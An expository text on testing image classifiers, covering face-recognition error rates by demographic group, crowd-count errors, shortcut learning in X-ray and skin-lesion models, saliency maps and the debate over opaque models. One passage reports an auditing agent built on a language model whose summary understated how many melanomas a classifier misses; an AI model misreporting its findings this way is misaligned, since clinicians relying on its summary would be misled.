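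In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, announced that it had come first in all the police-photograph searches in NIST's latest evaluation, including one against 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photographs than with its 2025 algorithm. The announcement gives no error rates, but Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a page from another vendor, gives some for a NIST test with 12 million photographs. When the threshold was set to allow a false match in 0.3% of searches for people not in the database, the best algorithm missed 0.12% of the people it should have found. By the formula for long watchlists, this implies about one false match in 4 billion comparisons.

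Neurotechnology's own algorithm missed 0.65% at that setting, more than five times as many as the best one. Without a threshold the two were almost level, failing to put the right person first in 0.13% and 0.10% of searches. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right face often came first but with a low score, too close to those of false matches to tell them apart, so a person had to decide.

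NIST measures demographic differences by searching for visa-style photographs among 727,975 border photographs. In examples from its guide, the false positive identification rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. In another example, the rates were no more than 3 times as high. NIST (2019) had already found that some of the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

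NIST warns that these rates do not apply to databases with a different mix of people. Its own database holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. If nearly all false matches are between women from the same region, the rate per listed woman is about 60 times as high for East Asian women, and about 50 times as high for West African women, as for East European women. Most of the difference between 200 and 19 would then come from how many women from each region are in the database.

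### The test of the British police search

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the Cognitec algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, and some police cadets under 18. It placed one custody-style picture of each person among about 180,000 real custody photographs, balanced by sex and by three ethnic groups. It then ran searches using other pictures of the same people, including selfies and phone photographs.

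In 3,513 mated searches without a threshold, the software ranked the right face first 3,510 times, or 99.91%. It ranked the right face second in two of the other three searches and could not process the picture in the third. The laboratory also ran 3,914 non-mated searches, with the person's photograph removed from the database.

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
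| TPIR, everyone | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| FPIR, everyone | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| FPIR, White | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| FPIR, Asian | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% | 43.7% |
| FPIR, Black | 0.0% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% | 51.0% |
| FPIR, Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| FPIR, Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |

At a threshold of 0.9, nobody triggered a false match, but the algorithm also rejected many true matches, and it rejected more in some groups than in others. The search found 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. At 0.8 it found about 99% of each group, but Black women triggered false matches in 9.9% of non-mated searches and Black men in 0.4%. A difference between groups appears only when some of their scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A tester who reported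 only the 99.91% would have missed these differences.

Police probably do not use the setting that gave no false matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a detection rate of over 99% at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, TPIR was only 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9 and did not reach 99% until the threshold fell to 0.8.

With only 401 subjects, some of the rates are imprecise. The standard error for Black women at 0.8 is 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The 0.04% rate for White subjects has a standard error as large as the rate itself and probably comes from a single false match. The rate for Black subjects is nearly 140 times as high, but one more false match among the White subjects could have roughly halved that ratio. It is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is, since the laboratory calculates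 that a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, with around 19 million custody images according to the Home Office. If both had the same mix of people, the formula for long watchlists implies that the share of non-mated searches with a false match would rise from 2.7% to as much as 94% at 0.8, and from 0.2% to about 19% at 0.85. The mix is different, and these figures are upper limits.

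A false match in this kind of search mainly affects someone whose photograph is in the database, who may become a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if the people searched for had the same ethnic and gender profile as people the police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9% of these candidates but 1% of the people searched for, while White men would make up 29% of the candidates and 69% of the people searched for. If equal numbers of probe images came from each group, Black women would make up 37% of the top false candidates. The laboratory concludes that the choice of people to search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias does. The drop from 37% to 9% supports this, but Black women's share of the false candidates would still be about nine times their share of the searches.

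### Crowd counts in unfamiliar scenes

The usual measure of a density estimator's accuracy on stored pictures is the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between the estimated and true counts. An error of 60 people may be tolerable in pictures that average 1,000 people, but not in pictures that average 80. Error figures from different datasets are therefore hard to compare.

Density estimators generally lose accuracy on scenes from a dataset they were not trained on, largely because the camera positions differ. A camera on a high roof shows each head as a few pixels, while one above a shop door shows the face and shoulders. A network trained on one view may miss people in the other, or count leaves and patterned seats as distant heads. The range of crowds in the training images also matters. A network trained only on thinly filled streets has not learned what a packed platform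 looks like, and a missed warning would do the most harm there.

An accurate total can also hide a dangerous local error. If a network counts 100 people too many on the left of the picture and 100 too few on the right, its error for the whole picture is zero. If the crowd on the right has reached six people per square metre and the estimate there is 20% low, the system will show 4.8, and an alert set at five will not go off. If the operator has measured the camera's position badly, converting heads per pixel into people per square metre adds further error, which a test of head counts does not detect.

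### Cameras, operators and outcomes

The photographers for the Cognitec test retook many of the pictures that had blur or closed eyes, and the final images had about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police, however, often start with a frame from a security camera or a doorbell. The National Physical Laboratory notes that scores vary with image quality, so the threshold may need adjusting for each use. When NIST (2021) announced a study of face recognition at airports, it acknowledged that the study had not covered cameras, "an influential variable", and advised airlines and immigration authorities to run further tests with their own equipment. Medical test sets are similarly incomplete if someone has already removed the badly positioned X-rays and blurred retinal photographs that a clinic would have to deal with.

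Tests of the software alone also leave out what people do with its output. In police searches, a trained operator and an investigating officer should both examine a possible match. They might reject nearly all the false matches, or they might accept a stranger who looks like the person sought, but the laboratory did not test this stage. A radiologist may read a scan differently when it shows the software's marks, so adding up the separate scores of doctor and software does not predict how well they will do together.

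A test on stored images counts every error the same, whatever its consequences would be. A false match that an officer would dismiss in seconds counts as much as one that would lead to an arrest. In screening, detecting a small cancer that would never have caused symptoms counts as a success, although in practice the patient may then have an operation she did not need. To learn whether patients live longer or police arrest the right people, researchers have to follow what happens after the software produces a result.

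## Experiments that show what a classifier relies on

Researchers use experiments to find out which parts of an image a network relied on, because counting errors on stored images does not show this. They change one thing in a picture, such as the letter in the corner of an X-ray, and see whether the network's score changes. They also train networks on deliberately skewed data, or calculate which pixels affect the score most. The founding experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used medical images.

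### A pneumonia model that could recognise the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on the images from Indiana.

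The AUC measures how often a classifier ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. The network did better on the mixture than on either part because, when the two patients come from different hospitals, knowing the hospital is usually enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had an AUC of 0.861. The AUC of such a rule is (a + b)/2, where a is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai (about 91%) and b is the share of patients without pneumonia who come from the NIH (about 80%).

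A network trained to name the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right were a strong clue, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. Another network classified 6,254 Mount Sinai images by whether they came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, and made no errors. The researchers later learned that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for one hospital could use differences between scanners as a shortcut for predicting it.

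None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital in its predictions. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the groups differed in how those cases were split between the hospitals. They trained a network on each group.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
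|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the same two hospitals, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. The skewed networks also appeared to do worse in Indiana than the balanced one, but this is less certain because the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced network runs from 0.645 to 0.819.

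### Markers, shoulders and ink

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks from similar data. They took their 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and all their negative images from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the disease perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models lost as much. The gap in performance also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

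They then edited the X-rays, first swapping the left/right markers between a healthy patient's image and an infected patient's. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected patient. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the healthy patient's odds more than the marker swap had, and none lowered the infected patient's odds more. In another healthy patient's X-ray, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. Because these results come from individual images, they show that the network used the markers and the shoulders but not how much either mattered for a typical patient.

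DeGrave and colleagues also trained a second kind of network to redraw negative X-rays so that they would pass as positive, and the reverse. It made the lungs more opaque, a real sign of COVID-19, but it also altered the markers and the edges of the image. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from real signs of the disease.

External validation may not reveal a shortcut if the new hospital shares it. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from X-rays taken at different hospitals, so if more men than women have the disease everywhere, a model that uses sex will seem to work everywhere. In an example with more serious consequences, from Zech and colleagues, patients with a collapsed lung have often already been treated with a chest tube when they are X-rayed. A network that relies on the tube could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss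 untreated patients in an emergency department.

Later researchers looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trained a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether an irrelevant property, such as sharpness, separates the positive images from the negative ones. The networks detected sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals.

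Changing the training can help too. Mai and Hall (2025), in *Noise Injection*, trained networks to tell COVID-19 from other pneumonia on only 509 images and added random speckle and grain to some of them. Averaged over 31 runs, the AUC at outside hospitals rose from 0.827 to 0.879, while the AUC on images from the original sources fell from 0.886 to 0.858. The COVID-19 and pneumonia training images came from the same Spanish region. When they came from unrelated hospital networks, the noise still helped, but performance dropped sharply at new sites with or without it.

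Shortcuts can also affect products on the market. Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a violet surgical pen. Winkler, Fink and colleagues tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), using three sets of pictures, each showing 130 moles and melanomas. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the network's melanoma scores, so harmless moles were more likely to trigger false alarms.

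A program can now do some of this testing. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, gave a language model tools for altering images and told it where doctors planned to use a classifier. When the plan was to use a well-known melanoma classifier on smartphone photographs from rural clinics, the program chose to test changes in brightness, zoom and compression. Modest changes in brightness cut sensitivity from 59% to 47%. The program wrote in its summary that the classifier would miss every third melanoma, but at 47% sensitivity it misses more than half. The classifier's AUC also fell by over 15% on real photographs from other hospitals, many of them badly lit or off-centre.

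### Race in the scan

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that neural networks could predict patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 from chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Radiologists generally believe that they can't do this themselves. This information is much harder to remove than ink on a mole, because the mole can be photographed again without the ink.

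The researchers tried to find out what the networks relied on. Models that used only body-mass index reached 0.55, and models that used only the diagnoses reached at most 0.61. Combining age, sex, disease and build gave about 0.65. Hiding the bones made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole, and they still did well after a filter had removed all visible anatomy. The information was spread through the image, so a developer could not simply remove it.

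These results show that a network trained to find pneumonia could use race to do so if race predicted the label in its training data, but they do not show that it does. The finding may depend on the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well from heart ultrasounds, but predicted race less accurately, and that the race predictions transferred poorly between institutions. Those networks seemed to predict race indirectly, through characteristics known to differ between racial groups.

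A developer who finds unequal error rates can try to correct them, for instance by penalising the gap during training or setting a different threshold for each group. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that such corrections can fail at new sites. As a hypothetical example, suppose a network gives false alarms on 4% of healthy patients X-rayed with a fixed machine and 14% of those X-rayed with a portable one. If 10% of group A and 60% of group B have portable X-rays, the false positive rates are 5% and 10%. The developer raises the threshold for group B until its rate is also 5%. At another hospital, where 10% of each group have portable X-rays, the rates would have been equal without the correction. The higher threshold makes the network miss more disease in group B there, because it was set to suit how the first hospital used its machines.

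### Simulating another scanner

Edits such as swapping a marker test one feature at a time, but a new scanner changes the whole image. Stammel and colleagues found that altering brightness or contrast poorly predicts the effects of a real change of scanner. They therefore trained a generative model to redraw an X-ray as if a different scanner had taken it. The model reduces the image to a set of numbers describing that picture, changes the recorded scanner type, and rebuilds the image from the same numbers. The result, which they call a counterfactual image, largely preserves the patient's anatomy.

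The researchers ran 18 pneumonia classifiers on the counterfactual images and on real ones from the other scanner, then compared the changes in performance. The correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five ordinary alterations. When they changed the patient's recorded sex instead, the correlation was 0.85, and the method correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall in 83% of comparisons. On mammograms, it predicted the direction correctly in 96% of comparisons but underestimated the size of the change, especially for one scanner. Many of the comparisons share a network design or a set of patients, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent comparisons would.

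The generative model had to be trained on images from the new scanner, but it didn't need their diagnoses. A hospital using the method would therefore still have to collect such images, but could avoid much of the cost of having doctors label them. The method can simulate only differences that someone has recorded, so researchers could not have used it to test for ink if nobody had noted which moles had ink around them.

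### How a saliency map is computed

A saliency map marks the parts of an image said to have influenced the model's output. To make the simplest kind, software holds the model's weights fixed and uses the same calculus as training to compute the gradient ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the score f changes with the brightness x_i of each pixel. It then colours the pixels with the largest gradients.

A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, which can be misleading. Suppose the score depends on one pixel and equals 2x until it reaches its maximum of 1, at x = 0.5. If x = 1, making the pixel slightly darker has no effect, so the gradient is 0, although the pixel is the only reason the score is high. Expected Gradients, the method DeGrave and colleagues used, avoids this by comparing the image with reference images:

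φ_i = average of (x_i − x′_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here x′ is a reference image and α is a random number between 0 and 1, so the program averages gradients along the path from the reference to the actual image. In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 2 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average is 1, which equals the pixel's full contribution to the score.

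Grad-CAM, another common method, uses the network's last set of filtered images, each a coarse grid. It weights each image by how strongly the score responds to it, adds the weighted images together and keeps the positive values. This produces a blurry patch of colour over part of the scan.

DeGrave and colleagues used their maps to decide what to test. The maps highlighted the markers, and swapping the markers confirmed that the network relied on them. It is riskier to show a doctor a map beside each diagnosis and treat a sensible-looking map as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

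### Whether the maps can be trusted

Adebayo and colleagues devised a basic check for saliency maps, which is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and redraw the map. If the map hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) report in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that some kinds of map fail this check, though their own Grad-CAM maps passed. A map that passes may still highlight the wrong place.

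Saporta and colleagues compared maps with areas that radiologists outlined and found that the maps located disease less accurately than radiologists did. Chapagai and colleagues repeated the comparison on 520 findings with two newer networks. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of findings with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer, a design that divides the image into patches. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

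A map that highlights the wrong place might still be useful as a sign that the diagnosis is wrong. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on NIH X-rays and ran them on 25,554 test images from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false positives, so there were many errors to detect. For each map, the researchers divided the share of the colour that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A value of 1 means the colour is no more concentrated on the chest than elsewhere.

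With the convolutional network, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags. When used to distinguish correct from incorrect flags on NIH images, this value had an AUC of only 0.48 for the convolutional network and 0.52 for the transformer. The network's confidence, measured by how far the score was from the threshold, had AUCs of 0.65 and 0.66 for the same task. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector tuned at the NIH never improved the detector by a useful amount.

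In Hanoi the maps made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with maps concentrated on the chest had been wrong slightly more often, so the detector treated concentration as a sign of error, but in Hanoi it was a sign that the flag was correct. Chapagai and colleagues think much of this reversal came from differences in which diseases the network flagged at each hospital. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags in Hanoi cut the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it only to 50%.

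The maps fail at this task because a network that wrongly reports pneumonia with high confidence has usually found something in the lungs that resembles pneumonia, so the map highlights the lungs. The study tested only one way of summarising a map, and many of the NIH labels are unreliable because software extracted them from written reports. More seriously, the study found that the convolutional network's sensitivity for fluid in the lungs fell from 42% to 0.8% at Stanford with the NIH threshold, although it still ranked the patients fairly well. A local sample of labelled images could correct this problem.

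### Face matching and crowd analysis

All these experiments depended on access to the network. Zech, DeGrave, Chapagai and their colleagues trained their own networks. Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial product, but they could give it pictures and record the scores. Companies that sell face matching software to police generally keep the weights secret, so outside researchers cannot compute gradients or retrain the network on skewed data.

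The National Physical Laboratory found far more false matches for Black women than for Black men in the British police search, but its figures do not show whether hairstyles, lighting or a shortage of training pictures caused the gap. Someone with permission to run the software could investigate by editing the hair or the lighting in the same photographs, running the searches again and comparing the similarity scores.

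Researchers can experiment more freely on face networks whose weights are public, but the results may not apply to a vendor's product. D'Amour and colleagues showed that copies of a network can fail in different ways even when they differ only in the random numbers used in training, and a vendor's network also differs in its data and design.

Crowd density estimators should be easier to examine, because their output is already a map of where the software has counted people. A tester could erase 30 people from a picture and check that the estimate falls by about 30, or add a hedge and check that it stays the same. But if the product shows the operator only an alert, the tester would need the vendor's help to see the map.

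### How often the failures occur

An experiment can prove that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. DeGrave and colleagues copied a way of collecting data that came close to the worst case, and Zech and colleagues artificially created the most extreme differences between hospitals in their study. The error rate in use also depends on how often the conditions for the failure arise. Suppose a melanoma classifier gives false alarms on 10% of harmless moles without ink and 50% of those with it. If 5% of a clinic's pictures of harmless moles show ink, the overall false alarm rate is 12%, but if half of them do, it is 30%. Researchers can measure the 10% and 50% rates by editing pictures, but someone has to go through the clinic's own photographs to find out how many show ink.

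## The argument over whether an explanation is needed

Most classifiers in hospitals and police vans give a score without reasons. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this rules them out for decisions that can seriously harm someone, while others think a good record of accuracy is enough. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "opaque", which people use for several different problems.

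### Secrecy, training and complexity

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) uses Jenna Burrell's classification of opacity. A system can be opaque because a company or government keeps it secret, because the people who deal with it lack technical training, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow.

These problems have different remedies. A regulator could make a company disclose a secret formula, and a hospital could train its doctors. Neither would help with a network's complexity, since even engineers can't read the reasons for its output from its weights.

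Secrecy can do harm even when the formula is simple. Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If staff mistyped 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms would contain at least one error. A defendant who can't see the formula can't tell whether an error changed the score.

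Police face matching software is usually hard to understand for three reasons. The vendor keeps the weights secret, few officers are engineers, and publishing the weights would not make the network any easier to follow.

### The argument from reasons

The case against opaque classifiers has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A decision that seriously affects a person must rest on reasons that someone can examine.
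2. An opaque classifier supplies no such reasons.
3. An opaque classifier should therefore not make or drive such decisions.

Quinn, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *The Three Ghosts of Medical AI*, defend the first premise by pointing to ordinary medical practice. Specialists have to justify their advice, and other doctors can question it. Patients who are told only the conclusion lack the information they need to give informed consent. Sparrow and Hatherley add that using black boxes to decide who gets care raises questions of procedural justice and respect for persons. On that view, the objection applies even when the software is right, so a hospital that rightly refuses a patient an operation still owes the patient a reason.

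The word "drive" in the conclusion also matters. A radiologist who reads every scan can let a classifier reorder the queue without treating its score as a reason for any diagnosis. But the classifier drives the decision if she recalls a woman only because the score passed the threshold.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades without being sure why it works. The philosopher Alex John London compares opaque classifiers to such treatments. *Data over dialogue* (2025) reports his conclusion that medicine should put accuracy before interpretability where the two conflict. It also reports the related argument that other people's minds are as opaque as software. A radiologist may recognise a tumour at once, and the reasons she gives afterwards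 may not be what led her to it.

If London's comparison works, it defeats the second premise. Doctors prescribe lithium because it helped patients in trials, which anyone can examine. They could cite a classifier's measured error rates in the same way. However, the comparison helps only classifiers with evidence of that quality. Drug trials record what happens to patients, while most AI devices in the United States reached the market without new clinical trials. A pill also contains the same chemical in every hospital, whereas a classifier's input images change when a hospital installs a new scanner.

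Rejecting an accurate classifier can also harm patients. In a screening programme with 60 cancers, replacing a classifier that has 90% sensitivity with a more interpretable one that has 85% would mean missing 9 cancers instead of 6. But this assumes that doctors act on alerts from both equally often. If they followed up 80% of the correct alerts from the opaque classifier and 90% of those from the interpretable one, they would find about 43 cancers with the first and 46 with the second.

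### Reliability as a reason

Durán and Jongsma defend computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a program's result if the program reliably produces trustworthy results, even if nobody can trace how it reaches them. In their example, hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the software that calculated it usually gets doses right.

The view's supporters propose four kinds of evidence for reliability, which they first worked out for computer simulations. Developers compare the output with known answers and experimental data, and check whether a result is an artefact of how they built the model. They also look at the record of successful and failed uses and ask experts to judge the system.

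Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. If a second program explains a skin cancer classifier by reporting how the classifier used a mole's size, shape and colour, the doctor needs a reason to believe that report, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a strong objection to explanations produced by separate software, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly.

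The main weakness of reliabilism is that a classifier can be reliable in one place and unreliable in another. Durán and Jongsma accept this, and say that Watson for Oncology, IBM's program for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. The X-ray network that missed almost all cases of fluid in the lungs at Stanford had done much better at the NIH, so a doctor at Stanford who relied on the NIH results would have been using good evidence that did not apply to Stanford.

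Doctors still have to decide what to do with a reliable result. If accurate software predicts that a premature baby is at raised risk of a serious infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Durán and Jongsma point out that both doctors are putting safety first, and argue that people should deliberate before acting on any result. Durán and Jongsma are less clear about transparency. They say that reliabilism does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

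### Readable models and added explanations

Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks developers should avoid the problem by building models people can read. She calls a model interpretable if it has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules, that makes it useful to someone. She reports that three rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

She contrasts this with building a black box and then a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the black box perfectly, it could replace it, so an explanation that is needed alongside the black box must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user may not know when.

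An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model works. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record, which both correlate with race. The explanation "high risk because he is black" might match most of its scores, although the program never uses race. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to COMPAS scores. Her criticism does not affect the gap in false positive rates, which ProPublica could measure without knowing how COMPAS worked.

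Rudin goes too far when she says that people who can't trust the explanation can't trust the black box either. A hospital may have tested the black box directly, and a poor explanation of it does not change the test results.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, and Boris Babic and colleagues, have also warned that after-the-fact explanations can mislead in health care. A plausible explanation can make a doctor more confident in a diagnosis without making the diagnosis more likely to be right. Saliency maps can do this, since they often highlight the lungs whether or not the network has correctly identified a lung disease. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.

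It is also hard to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested whether explanations could reproduce a model's predictions by adding up the effects each explanation assigned to the features and comparing the totals with the model's predictions on new data. Across 13 real datasets, all tables of features rather than images, the best method depended on how strongly the features were related to one another. Some widely used quality measures rated deliberately damaged explanations better than intact ones.

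### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, particularly when the data is a table with meaningful columns such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than switching algorithms did.

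*Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that other researchers still disagree, partly because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025) also found that an opaque model predicted hospital patients' falls better than an interpretable one. The interpretable model was still a substantial improvement on the scoring tool already in use, which may matter more to a hospital that has neither model.

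In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tested a model in which each feature makes a separate contribution:

g(risk) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here g is a fixed function, such as the logarithm of the odds. Each f_j is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each f_ij is a coloured chart for a pair of features. A doctor can look at every curve and chart. The researchers measured the AUC for predicting deaths from pneumonia and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

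| Model | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Curves only | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The model with curves and pairs matched or beat the opaque models. The table doesn't include a neural network, but an earlier neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, which would put it roughly level with the best readable model.

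All this evidence comes from tables of data, so we can conclude little from it about scans or faces. Rudin accepts that deep learning made networks much more accurate on images, though she thinks developers can make these networks partly interpretable without losing that accuracy. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) admits that simple scoring systems may be too inaccurate for complex data and suggests, among other designs, models based on prototypes. Such a network compares parts of a scan with stored examples and bases its score on the similarities. A doctor can see which examples affected the score, but she can't follow how the network computes similarity.

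### The pneumonia model and asthma

Caruana and colleagues built their model partly because of a problem in a mid-1990s project. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors considered these patients so vulnerable that they usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their risk below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home could have sent asthma patients away without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

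The researchers rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight. They knew ways to remove the pattern from the networks too, but they worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns nobody had noticed, such as one that rated pregnant women as low risk because they also received extra care.

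The claim that neural networks learned the asthma rule is an inference, because nobody found the rule inside one. The inference is reasonable, since the networks had learned from the same records. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the networks had "certainly" learned the rule, while Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, says "probably".

The case is difficult for reliabilism. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so using the asthma rule improved a model's score. It would also have improved the score at another hospital if that hospital sent asthmatic patients to intensive care too. Experts recognised the danger only after they could read the rule. A developer could have looked for the rule in a neural network by changing the asthma entry in patients' records and comparing the predictions. She could have done this for each of the 46 features, though she might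 have missed dangerous combinations.

Defenders of opaque models can reply that the prediction was correct and the researchers asked the wrong question. The records showed who died after normal care, whereas the hospital needed to know who would die without it. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, partly agrees, calling the unrepaired model good for health insurers but unsafe for treatment decisions. Reading a model doesn't settle such questions either. The 2015 model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the care these patients received was again the cause, but wanted to investigate further before changing the model.

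### What a developer, a doctor and a patient need

The asthma rule was useful to developers because they could repair the model. Developers can also start from a rough explanation and edit the input to test whether the explanation is right.

A doctor usually can't run such tests while a patient waits. She needs to know whether the result applies to this patient and, as Quinn and colleagues argue, why the software favoured one diagnosis over the alternatives. She also needs to know what information it used. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime and that many judges may not know this. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't know whether a risk score already includes the patient's smoking might count it twice or not at all.

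The choice of treatment is often what matters most to a patient. Quinn and colleagues describe software that recommends chemotherapy to prolong life without accounting for the possibility that the patient would prefer a shorter life with less suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that opacity doesn't cause this problem. The software could list several treatments, and the doctor could explain their risks and side effects even if they couldn't explain the algorithm.

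### A match on the street

Suppose police stop a man in a shopping street and tell him only that his similarity score was 0.64 and the threshold was 0.6. He can't contest this, because he doesn't know whose photograph he supposedly matched or why that person was on the watchlist.

The score alone isn't enough to judge how likely the match is to be right, because that also depends on how many people on the watchlist are passing the camera.

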